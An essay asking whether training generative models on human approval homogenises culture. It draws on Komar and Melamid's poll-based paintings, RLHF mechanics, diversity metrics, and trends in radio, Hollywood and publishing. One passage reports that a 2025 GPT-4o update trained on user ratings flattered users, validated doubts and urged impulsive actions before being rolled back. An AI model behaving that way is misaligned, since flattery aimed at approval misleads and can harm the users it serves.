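# Does optimising generative models for mass approval homogenise culture?

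## What does it mean to optimise a model for mass approval, and what would count as homogenised culture?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, pictures, music or video on request. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT train them partly on approval. People, or other models standing in for them, rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more of the kinds of answers that rate well. Critics fear that this homogenises culture, meaning that the stories, essays and images in circulation grow more alike. This fear combines three claims, which are that the models are narrow, that training for approval made them narrow, and that culture has narrowed because people use them. The first could be true without the other two. A model could be narrow for another reason, such as its training text, and a narrow model could leave culture unchanged if people rewrote its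 output heavily or mostly used it for practical tasks such as tax forms.

### Painting by opinion poll

In the 1990s Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, two Russian émigré artists in New York, tried to make art directly from mass approval. The *Director's Introduction* from Dia, the arts centre that put the project online, describes it as an attempt to find out what art would look like if it had to please as many people as possible. *Komar and Melamid Discover Pleistocene Taste* (Dissanayake, 1998) recounts that in late 1993 pollsters telephoned 1,001 American adults and asked what they liked in a painting, including whether they preferred indoor or outdoor scenes, wild or domestic animals, and sharp angles or soft curves. Melamid told The Nation (1994) that the exercise cost $40,000.

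According to the *List of USA Survey Results*, 44% of respondents named blue as their favourite colour, while 12% chose green, the next most popular. Outdoor scenes were preferred by 88% and indoor ones by 5%, and 60% wanted paintings to look realistic, while 30% preferred them "different-looking". The artists gave each winning element space on the canvas roughly in proportion to its votes, according to the University Art Museum's exhibition notes. *America's Most Wanted* is a blue lakeside landscape containing George Washington, some children, two deer and a hippopotamus. The museum observes that many people like historical figures and many like wild animals, but few would ask for a painting of Washington with a hippopotamus.

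Komar and Melamid then repeated the poll in thirteen more countries and on the web. Dissanayake compared the first ten countries and found that their "most wanted" pictures differed only in small details. Kenya's and China's are both idealised blue landscapes, but Kenya's has Mount Kilimanjaro and China's has rice paddies and a water buffalo. Holland's most wanted painting was abstract, and Seemel (2026), in *Komar and Melamid's Handmade Version of AI-generated Art*, identifies it as the only exception among the eleven countries she covers.

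The polls don't show that humanity has a single taste in pictures. Some of the likeness between the paintings came from the artists, who worked from a shared template, an ideal landscape after the seventeenth-century painter Domenichino, according to *This is Not a Book*, ARTMargins' review of the project's book. In *Kenya*, the pollsters caution that the 500 literate people they interviewed in three cities do not represent the country. In Russia, light blue led green by only 24% to 22%, according to the *Russian Survey Results*. Much of the uniformity also came from the format of the questions. When the artists asked people at public meetings what they would commission with unlimited money, the replies that Seemel quotes included an "abstract of scared cats" and a family portrait with the wife by Modigliani and the grandchildren, in hockey gear, by Ben Shahn. Melamid had expected more surprising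 results and told The Nation that the poll was at fault, "not the people".

So the procedure produced paintings that were less varied than people's tastes. When 60% preferred realism, the picture was wholly realistic, and the 30% who wanted something different-looking got none of it. Respondents were also asked only about separate features, never about the finished painting. Arden's thesis *The Impossible Public* quotes the critic Arthur Danto's objection that the result was incompatible with what most people want *of* a painting, even if it contained what they want *in* one.

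### How training brings approval into a model

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. Given the words "The lighthouse keeper opened the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities one word at a time. A thousand continuations from a good base model will be roughly as varied as the writing it learned from, including the bad writing. But a base model makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text.

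All the training that follows is called post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company post-trains ChatGPT by applying supervised fine-tuning to a base model and then running reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. This teaches it to answer a question instead of continuing the question's text, but it also passes on the habits of whoever wrote the examples.

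In the next stage, preference tuning, a rater might see a request for a short story about a lighthouse, along with two answers. In story A, the keeper's daughter relights the lamp during a storm, and her estranged father steers home by it. Story B is the lamp's maintenance log, in which the handwriting changes halfway through and nobody remarks on it. The rater has a few minutes and a queue of other pairs, and picks A. The developer uses many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer to predict how raters would choose. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. If seven raters in ten choose A, g is about 0.85.

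Three in ten raters preferred the logbook, but the only trace of their preference is a somewhat smaller gap. ARTMargins reports that, at one of the public discussions, Komar illustrated the trouble with averages by asking whether, if he ate a whole chicken and Melamid went hungry, the statistics would have each of them eating half.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this process would push the language model towards anything that scores highly, including gibberish that the reward model wrongly rates well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model moves away from its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.) For a single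 answer, the penalty is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, multiplied by β, a strength that the developer sets. If an answer becomes ten times likelier, the penalty is 2.3 × β. With β at 0.1, that is 0.23 points, well below the 0.85 by which story A beats story B, so the gain from shifting towards A outweighs the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original spread of answers.

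Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, and β has the same role. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. This training does not use raters' preferences, so any loss of variety at that stage is not caused by optimising for approval.

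### Whose approval

"Mass approval" can come from several sources. Companies pay raters, often contractors who follow written guidelines. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes determine a public ranking, so a company has reason to please those visitors even if it never trains on their votes. AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, are cheap enough to grade far more answers than people could. Their grades indirectly reflect the human preferences or developer's instructions from which they learned what to favour.

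The clearest public account of training a model on users' approval concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day.

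User approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to launch it. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and then a small group of users tried the model before launch and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the model anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI suspects that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It thought the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Flattery is different from sameness, however, and OpenAI reported nothing about how varied the model's answers were.

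In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference". Komar and Melamid had the same problem with one painting per country. Unlike a painting, a chatbot could give different people different answers, or give the same person a different answer on a second try.

### Three kinds of variety

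How much of that freedom models use depends on which differences one looks at. Variety within a model is how much one model's answers to the same request differ. Convergence across models is how similar the answers from different companies' models are. Variety across people is how much one person's work differs from another's, with or without AI help.

Models might each be repetitive without resembling one another, in which case a reader could recover some variety by switching between them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested this by having 25 models each write 50 answers to the same open-ended requests, then gathering the 50 most similar answers for each request. If each model were repetitive in its own way, all 50 would have come from a single model. On average they came from about eight, so switching helps less than one might hope, at least for those requests.

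Only variety across people is directly relevant to culture. Culture would count as homogenised if the works different people make, publish or read had become more alike than comparable works used to be, or than they would be without the models. A chatbot that tells everyone the same joke would not meet this definition until people started repeating the joke.

Homogenisation in this sense doesn't require any individual work to get worse. Suppose four writers each produce a story, first alone and then with the same assistant, and readers rate the results out of ten:

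| Writer | Plot, working alone | Rating | Plot, with the assistant | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bank robbery goes wrong | 5 | A daughter relights the lighthouse | 7 |
| 2 | A couple divides its furniture | 6 | A daughter relights the lighthouse | 7 |
| 3 | A ghost haunts a call centre | 4 | A daughter relights the lighthouse | 7 |
| 4 | Cannery workers go on strike | 7 | Cannery workers go on strike | 8 |

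Every story improves, and the average rises from 5.5 to 7.25, while the number of plots falls from four to two. Each writer was right to accept the help, and someone who reads only one of the stories is better off, but anyone who reads several gets less variety. A rater who compares the two versions of writer 3's story will reasonably prefer the new one and never learn that two other writers have turned in the same plot. Ratings of single works or pairs cannot reveal this, so someone has to measure the whole collection.

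### How researchers measure variety

The most common method uses text embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, which act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings are near one another. Researchers embed all the answers and average the distances between pairs. A small average means that the answers are alike. The method works even when texts are paraphrased, which makes it useful for stories and essays. But it may place two stories close together because both concern lighthouses, even if one is a tragedy and the other a farce. It also needs a fair comparison, because answers to the same request will be close together simply because they share a subject. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this shared subject explains much of the similarity in *Artificial Hivemind*, though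 some remains after they allow for it.

It is also hard to tell whether an average distance of, say, 0.3 is large. Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a more intuitive measure, adapted from the way ecologists count the effective number of species in a habitat. A score of *m* means that a collection is as diverse as *m* completely dissimilar items. To compute it, one fills a table with the similarity of every item to every other, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and divides each entry by the number of items, *n*. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and show how the collection is spread across distinct directions. It ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

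If different plots count as wholly dissimilar, the four stories written alone score 4. The assisted stories have eigenvalues of 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and score about 1.75. Their score is below 2 because three of the four share the lighthouse plot. Researchers can adjust how much this kind of dominance affects the score by choosing its "order". The figure of 1.75 is for order 1. At order 2, which gives common items more weight, the same stories score 1.6, while orders below 1 are more sensitive to rare items, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) shows. The choice of order therefore matters a good deal to anyone worried about unusual work disappearing.

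The Vendi score is calculated from a table of similarities between items, so it misses whatever the table misses. It can also change with details of the set-up. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) found that 73 websites people built with AI help amounted to about 12 effectively different designs at order 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 15. Comparing only the top part of each page raised the figure to as high as 16. The score also doesn't measure quality, so a collection of unrelated nonsense would score very high.

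Exact matching is a much cruder measure. Researchers ask a model many times for something short, such as a first name, a colour or a number, then count how many different answers it gives and how often the most common one appears. Anyone can check the result, and it doesn't depend on an embedding model. But the method is useless for stories, because two versions of the same plot won't match word for word. Even with short answers, it counts "river" and "a river" as different unless someone standardises the wording first. It also needs a human baseline, because people often give the same answers too. In Komar and Melamid's poll, 44% of Americans said blue, so a model that says blue 44% of the time matches their rate, while one that always says blue leaves out the colours that about half of them named.

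## Did Hollywood's pursuit of hits narrow its films?

Komar and Melamid painted one picture per country, so people outside the majority got nothing. A competing painter could work for those people, but might well paint another blue lake for the majority instead. The economist Peter Steiner explained why in 1952, when he was writing about radio.

To apply his model to television, suppose that 78% of viewers want programmes of type A, 19% want type B and 3% want type C. Viewers divide evenly among the channels that show their type, and they switch off if no channel does. Each channel earns money in proportion to its audience. The first channel shows A. The second also shows A, because half of the A viewers (39%) is a larger audience than all of the B viewers (19%). The third and fourth channels show A too, because they would get 26% and 19.5%. A fifth A channel would get only 15.6%, so the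 fifth channel shows B. No channel shows C until roughly the thirty-second, because until then another A or B channel would draw more than 3%.

If one owner instead controls all the channels, a second A channel brings in no new viewers, because everyone who wants A is already watching. A channel showing B adds 19% of the audience and one showing C adds 3%, so the owner shows all three types, as long as 3% of the audience is enough to cover a channel's cost. In this model, a monopoly offers more variety than competition does.

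The result depends heavily on the assumption that viewers switch off when they can't get their favourite type. If B and C viewers will put up with A, the owner can run a single A channel and keep everyone. The model also doesn't account for how much people care. An advertiser pays the same for a viewer who left the set on as for one who waited all week for the programme.

### Radio after the mergers

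American radio later provided something close to a test. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let companies own more stations in the same local market, and it relaxed the limits most in large markets. *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2001) compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997, measuring variety by the number of formats, such as "country" or "top 40". The average number of owners per market fell from 18.6 to 14.9, while the average number of formats rose from 11.5 to 14.8.

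Most of that rise had little to do with mergers. In markets with fewer than 15 stations, the number of owners hardly changed, yet the number of formats still rose by 2.7. In markets with more than 30 stations, which lost about nine owners each, it rose by 4.2. In the main estimate, losing one owner added about 0.15 of a format, so mergers added roughly half a format to the average market. That gain disappears when the estimate accounts for each market's trend since 1989, and in one simpler version of the calculation, mergers reduced variety. The evidence is stronger that mergers slowed the opening of new stations and raised the number of formats per station.

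Owners spread their stations across formats less neatly than Steiner's monopolist would. Two stations with the same owner in the same market were slightly less likely than unrelated stations to share a format (5.0% against 5.8%), but much more likely to have similar formats (27.7% against 17.6%). Berry and Waldfogel suspect that owners were filling gaps that a competitor might otherwise have entered. Different formats can also play many of the same songs. Of the 30 most played songs on rock stations, 14 were also in the top 30 on alternative stations, so a town could gain a format without hearing much new music.

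The radio study partly supports Steiner. Concentrated ownership doesn't have to reduce variety, and owners avoid exact copies of their own products, though their new products may differ only slightly from their existing ones.

### Franchises took the money

A film earns the same from an indifferent ticket buyer as from a devoted one. *Examining The Franchise Economy*, from the newsletter cprfilm (2026), classified all 4,751 films that played in at least 500 US cinemas between 2000 and early 2026. Its franchise category includes sequels, prequels, spin-offs, remakes, films of television shows, and the first film of any series that later got a second. Franchise films' share of the US box office rose from 37% in 2000 to 69% in 2025, while their share of these wide releases rose only from about one in five to one in four.

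Under the rule about first films, an original can become a franchise film years after its release, as *Finding Nemo* did. Recent hits have had less time to get sequels, so the figures probably understate the rise.

Ticket sales for originals, meanwhile, fell from $5.1 billion to $3.2 billion, not adjusted for inflation. The median original took $33 million in 2008–14 but only $6 million in 2021–25. The median franchise film also fell, from $103 million to $70 million, so franchises pulled ahead mostly because originals fell much further. The middle of the market shrank the most. In the early 2000s, 60% of widely released originals took between $15 million and $90 million, but by 2021–25 only 28% did. Adult dramas and mid-budget thrillers used to fall in this range, and cprfilm thinks that such films either moved to streaming or stopped getting wide releases.

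Other counts show the same trend, though the figures depend on what is counted. Quartz's *The Hollywood movie franchise has taken over the box office* looked only at the films that made up half of each year's takings and concluded that a franchise share of around 40% had become normal by the late 2010s. The business site Verdict reports that remakes and sequels filled an average of two of each year's top ten places in the 1980s and seven between 2010 and 2024. *The Impact of Originality in a Transitioning Movie Industry* (Graber-Lipperman, 2019) also counts adaptations of books, comics and well-known events as non-original. By that definition, non-original films took 10 of the top 25 places in 2000 and 24 in 2018.

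According to TechSpot (2024), nine of the ten biggest films of 2024 were sequels, though people often say all ten were. The tenth was *Wicked*, which TechSpot classes as a prequel. It found three "original" films in the top twenty, but one was *The Garfield Movie*, and the other two, *It Ends with Us* and *The Wild Robot*, were adapted from novels.

Three-quarters of wide releases are still originals by cprfilm's count. The films people paid to see changed far more than the films studios released, and studios contributed to that change. *The Absurdities of 'Franchise Fatigue' and Sequelitis* (Ball, 2019) reports that the six largest studios cut their annual releases by 20% after 2000 and concentrated on franchises, while their share of the box office rose from 69% to 81%. Ball estimates that marketing a typical box-office champion costs more than $100 million. A small drama that opens on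 the same weekend has a far smaller marketing budget, so ticket sales don't reflect audience preference alone.

Ball nevertheless thinks that audiences made the choice. By 2019 Americans and Canadians were buying nearly 35% fewer cinema tickets per person than in 2002, but the 25 biggest films of each year sold as many per person as ever. Almost all of the decline was in tickets for smaller films, even though there were more of these films than before. Nearly half of the decline came before studios turned to franchises, which weakens the case that sequels drove audiences away. He argues that people have good screens and plenty to watch at home, so they now go out mainly for spectacle or for films they don't want spoiled.

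That explanation of why small films lost their cinema audience seems right. But we don't know how originals would do with franchise-sized budgets and campaigns, because studios make so few on that scale. *Sinners*, a 2025 vampire film, became the highest-grossing original in 15 years, which suggests that some demand for originals remains.

How people buy tickets also favours the familiar. As Graber-Lipperman points out, a filmgoer pays for one film before seeing any of it, and choosing a known series reduces the risk of a wasted evening. Box-office takings therefore measure what people expect to like, at least in the opening week, even though those people might have enjoyed a stranger film more.

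### How approval enters a studio's decisions

Studios also have to guess which films will succeed, and they guess badly. Waldfogel (2015), in *Cinematic Explosion*, quotes the screenwriter William Goldman's line that "nobody knows anything." Bigger budgets tend to draw bigger audiences, but the link is weak, and by industry accounts perhaps one project in ten pays for itself. Major studios were spending an average of $100 million per film on production alone. With so much money at risk and success so hard to predict, a sequel is attractive because the earlier film has already drawn an audience.

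In Ball's example, a studio could spend $50 million on a film that might return $25 million at best, or $200 million on one that might start a franchise earning $100 million twice a year from spin-offs, plus merchandise. The second bet can be better even if it usually fails. This also explains why studios keep reviving properties that audiences have turned down. Universal tried to launch a series of linked monster films with *Dracula Untold*, failed, tried again at greater expense with *The Mummy*, failed again, and handed the material to another producer for a third attempt. Audience approval can hardly explain this, since the studio was betting on a familiar name in which the public had twice shown little interest.

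Foreign sales give studios more reason to make films that need little local knowledge. China's box office grew by 900% in the decade to 2019, according to Ball, but studios kept only about 25% of Chinese ticket sales, compared with 50–60% at home. The incentive is therefore smaller than the gross sales suggest, and Ball's figures don't show that it changed any scripts.

Test screenings come later, when a studio shows an unfinished cut to a recruited audience and collects its reactions. These reactions can change the film. In the first version of *Fatal Attraction* (1987), Glenn Close's character kills herself. Test audiences disliked this, so Paramount shot a new ending in which her lover's wife shoots her. But one example doesn't show whether screenings make films in general more alike. To find out, researchers would need to compare many films before and after testing, and studios rarely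 release the earlier cuts.

Forecasting software such as Cinelytic uses details like a planned film's genre, budget and stars to estimate what it would earn. A program that learns from past releases has little evidence about a project that resembles none of them, so it would probably favour familiar projects. This is an inference from how such tools work, and it is hard to test because a script that a studio turned down has no box-office record.

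A long record of film plots complicates the idea that the pursuit of hits narrowed Hollywood's films. *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords* (Sreenivasan, 2013) scored the novelty of American films released between 1929 and 1998, using the keywords that visitors to the Internet Movie Database attach to films, such as "class-difference" or "tied-to-a-chair". A keyword scores log(1/*p*)/log *N*, where *N* is the number of films released so far and *p* is the share of them with that keyword. When *N* is 10,000, a keyword found in one film in ten scores 0.25, one found in one film in a hundred scores 0.5, and a completely new one scores 1. A film's novelty is the average over its keywords. A second score does the same for pairs of keywords, so it also measures new combinations of old elements.

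The median novelty score for single keywords fell between 1929 and 1945 and rose in the mid-1960s, when a new generation of directors changed Hollywood's themes and style. Both changes were small, and the most common scores in every decade lay between 0.53 and 0.63. Sreenivasan attributes the early dip to block booking, the studios' practice of making cinemas take films in bundles, which guaranteed that even dull films were shown. If he is right, novelty fell when studios depended less on the public's response to each film.

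He also found that revenue rises with novelty up to a moderate level and then falls. A studio that could predict revenue perfectly and tried to maximise it would therefore avoid the most predictable plots as well as the strangest ones.

Sreenivasan's series ends before most of the growth in franchises. It also compares each film with earlier films, not with others from the same year. If a hundred films shared a new idea in one year, most would still score as inventive. His results are therefore better evidence of how inventive films were than of how much they differed from one another.

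### Did narrower casting serve the audience?

Films can also narrow in who makes them and who appears in them. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have tracked this since 2014. Their latest cinema report, *Hollywood Diversity Report 2026 Part 1* by Ramón, Tran and colleagues (2026), covers 109 of the top English-language releases of 2025. The companion report on streaming, *Hollywood Diversity Report 2026* (2026), covers the 89 English-language originals that the major services released in 2025. The cinema figures below come from Luna's *Hollywood's top films were less diverse in 2025* (2026) in the Los Angeles Times and TheWrap's *Women Directed Just Over 10% of 2025’s Biggest Films* (2026).

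| Films of 2025 | In cinemas | Streaming originals |
|---|---|---|
| Women among leads | 37% | 58.4% |
| Women among directors | 10.1% | 23.6% |
| Women among writers | 27% (films with at least one) | 37.1% |
| People of colour among leads | 23% | 36% |
| People of colour among directors | 22% | 31.5% |

In cinemas, the share of female leads fell by about ten points from 2024, when it had nearly reached parity, and the share of female directors was the lowest since 2018. The share of directors who were people of colour rose slightly, from 20.2% to 22%, but people of colour make up 45.2% of the US population. Representation looks better in streaming films, but these tend to have smaller budgets. Some 58% of streaming originals cost less than $20 million, compared with 28% of cinema releases, and only two of the eight streaming originals that cost $100 million or more had a female lead. The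 share of streaming leads who were people of colour also fell from 51% in 2024 to 36% a year later. With swings this large, a single year's figures are weak evidence of a trend.

UCLA's researchers argue that studios are ignoring their own customers. Among 2025 cinema releases, films in which 41–50% of the cast were people of colour had the highest median takings in the US and worldwide. UCLA's *Hollywood Diversity Report 2025* (2025) found that the same band led the domestic box office among 2024 films. Michael Tran, a co-author, said in a statement that studios were "leaving money on the table". If he is right, Hollywood has narrowed its films in a way that doesn't even please the mass audience.

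In *Do diverse movies really make more money*, the film-data researcher Stephen Follows found the evidence for that claim weak. UCLA sorts films by cast diversity into bands about ten percentage points wide, but by his account it counts only eight cast members per film, so changing one actor moves a film by 12.5 points, more than the width of a band. The top band has also varied over the series: 21–30% came first six times, 31–40% four times and 41–50% five times. The comparison also does not adjust for budget, genre or the size of the release.

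Follows then took the 100 highest-grossing films of each year from 2000 to 2025 and tested the link between diversity and takings in 108 ways, varying the definition of diversity, the statistical model and the controls. The results ranged from an 11% fall in takings to a 7% rise. The median was a 2% fall, and 86% of the results were within 5% of zero. Earlier studies are also weak evidence that diversity raises takings. Of the 29 he reviewed, 16 found a positive link, but nine of those hadn't controlled for other differences between films. UCLA's own streaming volume calls its evidence on ratings "less than conclusive". Films with the least diverse casts had the highest median rating, but there were only two of them.

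I put more weight on Follows's exercise than on any single year's bands, if only because it shows how easily the answer changes with the method.

Even so, his sample contains only successful films, so it can't show how the films that nobody financed would have done. But audiences didn't measurably punish or reward diverse casts, which undermines the commercial excuse and makes public taste a poor explanation for who gets the leading roles. The pattern that survived all his checks was that the most diverse casts were concentrated in the films that were cheapest to make.

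### Outside the big releases

Most films never get a wide cinema release. Waldfogel counted US productions listed on the Internet Movie Database and found a few hundred in 1980, about 2,000 just before 2000 and nearly 7,000 in 2012. Cheaper cameras explain much of this growth. A professional film camera cost about $250,000, but by 2008 a digital camera that could shoot high-definition video cost $2,000. Online services then gave filmmakers another way to sell their work. Of roughly 6,000 US films made in 2010, 534 played in cinemas, but 1,230 were on sale at Amazon by late 2013.

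Better record-keeping in the database could account for some of that growth. Waldfogel therefore checked submissions to the Sundance Film Festival, which charges an entry fee, and found that they rose from 1,285 in 2004 to 2,021 in 2008.

The mix of genres shows little sign of narrowing either. In both 1980 and 2012, action made up a quarter of the year's 200 most popular films, comedy 30% and drama just under 20%. Among all films, action fell from a quarter to 11% and drama rose from 18% to 30%. Genre is a coarse measure, since a heist film and a superhero sequel can both count as action. But the genre mix and cprfilm's count of releases together suggest that the pursuit of hits narrowed the range of films that made a lot of money in cinemas much more than the range of films people made.

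Some of the extra films found audiences. Independent films' share of the US box office rose from about 20% in 2005 to more than 40% in 2012, and their share of the weekly top-20 DVD lists rose from 20% in 2000 to 50%. This appears to conflict with Ball's figure of 81% for the six big studios in 2019. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because Waldfogel counts a film as independent if no major studio helped to produce it, even if one released and advertised it.

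His explanation for these successes draws on Goldman's line. Suppose a record label can sign 100 acts and knows exactly how popular each will be. If costs fall and it can sign 300, the 200 extra acts are all less popular than the first 100, and listeners gain little. But if the label is mostly guessing, some of the extra acts turn out to be more popular than its first choices. Aguiar and Waldfogel's *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* applies this reasoning to recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008. It estimates that the benefit to listeners may be more than ten times what it would be if the industry could predict which products would succeed. Waldfogel's *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* extends the argument to books and television.

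Hollywood also has more competition from abroad. China's *Ne Zha 2* was the highest-grossing film in the world in 2025 and only the second from outside Hollywood to come first, according to Luna. But it is a sequel, so the new competition hasn't necessarily brought a different strategy.

Streaming ought to suit unusual films better than cinemas do. A subscriber who dislikes a film can stop after ten minutes and lose only that time. The service is in much the same position as Steiner's single owner, because it gains less from another film for viewers who are already satisfied than from one that keeps somebody else subscribed. Graber-Lipperman compared cinema releases with 81 Netflix titles and found signs that originals don't suffer the same disadvantage on Netflix, although the Netflix titles have no ticket sales to compare.

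The supply of such films has shrunk, however. UCLA's streaming researchers used to study the 100 most watched English-language originals of the year, but in 2025 the major services released only 89 in total. The researchers link the earlier decline to a push for profit. Of those 89, 28 were comedies, including 18 romantic comedies.

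## Did publishing's pursuit of bestsellers narrow its books?

A book costs far less to make than a film, so a publisher can survive many more failures than a studio, which ought to leave room for unusual work. In 1970 Holt, Rinehart and Winston published *The Bluest Eye*, the first novel by an editor, Toni Morrison, with a first printing of 1,500 copies at most. It sold barely 2,000 in its first year and had gone out of print four years later. But an editor who worked in the same building as Morrison admired it and bought her next two novels. Morrison had won the Nobel Prize by the time Oprah Winfrey chose *The Bluest Eye* for her book club, thirty years after it came out. Its sales reportedly reached 800,000.

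Isen (2025) tells this story in *Publishing's Gambling Problem* to argue that the novel might not get a second chance today. One famous success can't establish that, because we don't hear about the novelists whom publishers dropped in 1974. But court records and interviews with people in the trade show how publishers' choices of books have changed.

### Fewer owners

*Middlemen* (McGrath, 2018) recounts how international media companies absorbed many of America's long-standing publishing houses in the 1980s and 1990s. Bertelsmann bought Bantam Books in 1977, Doubleday Dell in 1986 and Random House in 1998, then combined Random House with Penguin in 2013, according to the United States District Court for the District of Columbia's 2022 ruling that stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster (*United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA*). By 2021 five companies, known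 as the Big Five, sold nearly 60% of American trade books, meaning books for general readers. Dan Sinykin's history *Big Fiction* (2023), which Miller discusses in *Literature & Me, a review essay*, argues that this conglomeration changed American literature as well as the business.

Publishing can have fewer owners without producing fewer kinds of book. Penguin Random House has close to 100 imprints, editorial groups with their own names and specialities. In 2019 it reorganised Random House's divisions so that they would compete less with one another, roughly as Steiner's single owner would.

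A merger may still hurt an author with an unusual manuscript. Editors disagree about what a book is worth, and in one case at the trial the winning bidder offered four times as much as anyone else. An unusual novel needs one editor who values it far more than others do, and combining imprints or budgets makes that editor a little harder to find.

### The sales record follows the author

Around 2001 Nielsen BookScan (now Circana BookScan) began tracking how many copies each book sold. An editor could now look up how an author's last book had done at another publisher. McGrath, who studies how publishers use data, told Isen that relying on such figures to justify decisions has made the industry more cautious. She also pointed out that people in publishing always think the industry was bolder ten years ago.

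People in publishing call an author's past sales "track", and a bad track is hard to overcome. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt paid Jeanna Kadlec $150,000 for a memoir, *Heretic*. HarperCollins then bought the company, and HarperCollins staff went on strike for months around the book's publication. *Heretic* sold a few thousand copies. Several editors cited that figure when they turned down her next project, which she eventually sold for $30,000.

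Joseph Osmundson fared little better, despite a good sales record. Norton paid $15,000 for his essay collection *Virology*, which earned back its advance in three months. Publishers then rejected his novel or offered about the same amount, because he had no history of publishing fiction. Isen chose both cases to illustrate a complaint, so we can't infer from them how common such treatment is.

Sales records don't hurt first-time authors, though, because a new author has no disappointing figures. McGrath says that publishers find debuts attractive for this reason. The system is hardest on someone whose unusual first book sold modestly and who needs two or three more to find readers, which was Morrison's position in 1971.

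### From comp title to advance

A publisher has to forecast a debut's sales from those of comp titles, which are earlier books that resemble it in subject, literary merit or the author's background. Gordis (2024), in *Bad Nostalgia*, recalls learning early in her publishing career that a comp should generally be no more than five years old, and that it should have attracted attention and sold fairly well.

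Suppose someone expands the lighthouse keeper's maintenance log into a novel. An editor might compare it to a popular historical novel set on a remote island, which sold 20,000 hardbacks, or to an experimental novel made of documents, which sold 3,000. The editor enters the expected sales, the cover price and the likely costs of production and marketing into a profit and loss statement, and uses it to estimate an advance, the money the publisher pays the author up front against future royalties.

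Standard hardback royalties are 10% on the first 5,000 copies, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that. If the book costs $28, the author would earn $73,500 on 20,000 copies ($14,000 + $17,500 + $42,000) but only $8,400 on 3,000. A real statement also covers e-books and audio, and the advance need not equal the expected royalties. But the District Court found that the sales estimate matters more than any other figure in the statement, and here that estimate depends on which of two books the editor considers similar.

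Editors sometimes pay more than the statement supports because they love a book, think it might win a prize or see its category growing. At one auction, Penguin Random House's Viking imprint had approval to bid $700,000 and paid $775,000. But an editor at one of the Big Five publishers told Isen that he must persuade an editorial board and then submit a formal proposal, which his superiors can reject.

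The forecast then influences how hard the publisher tries to sell the book. Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster spent an average of less than $10,000 marketing a book with an advance below $250,000, and between $40,000 and $90,000 on one with a larger advance. Under written guidelines at Crown, then a division of Penguin Random House, a book with expected sales above 25,000 copies or an advance above $150,000 got its own publicist and a tour of five to 15 markets. Other books got a contact in the publicity department and a smaller tour, if any.

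Bookshops use comps too, when they decide months before publication how many copies to order. *The Structural Inequality of Comp Titles*, by Open Letter, a small press that publishes translations, explains that these comps have to come from a publisher of similar size with a similar marketing budget. Open Letter therefore couldn't use Han Kang's *The Vegetarian*, published by Crown, as a comp for its own edition of Bae Suah's *A Greater Music*, even though the two novelists had similar standing in South Korea and shared an English translator. Open Letter guesses that a typical shop would have ordered 12 to 15 copies of Bae's novel from Crown but only one or two from Open Letter, though it admits that it invented these numbers to illustrate the point.

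Bookshops order extra copies of a likely hit because they lose more money by running out than by returning unsold books. Suppose 80 customers want a $27 novel. A shop that orders exactly 80 copies makes about $1,015. If it orders 120 and returns 40, it makes $965, which is $50 less. If it orders only 32, it makes $536, nearly $480 less, because most people who find the book out of stock don't buy it there. The calculation leaves out the shelf space the spare copies take up, which could have held a small press's book.

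### A few books pay for the rest

The ruling also explains why publishers care so much about hits. According to an internal Penguin Random House presentation, only 35 books in 100 make a profit, and the top 4% of those profitable books, or one or two in every hundred overall, generate 60% of the profitability. Madeline McIntosh, then head of the company's US business, named *Where the Crawdads Sing*, *Fifty Shades of Grey* and *Gone Girl* among them and testified that such books sell far beyond expectations. Fortune (2022) reports that executives also testified about bestsellers they had failed to acquire.

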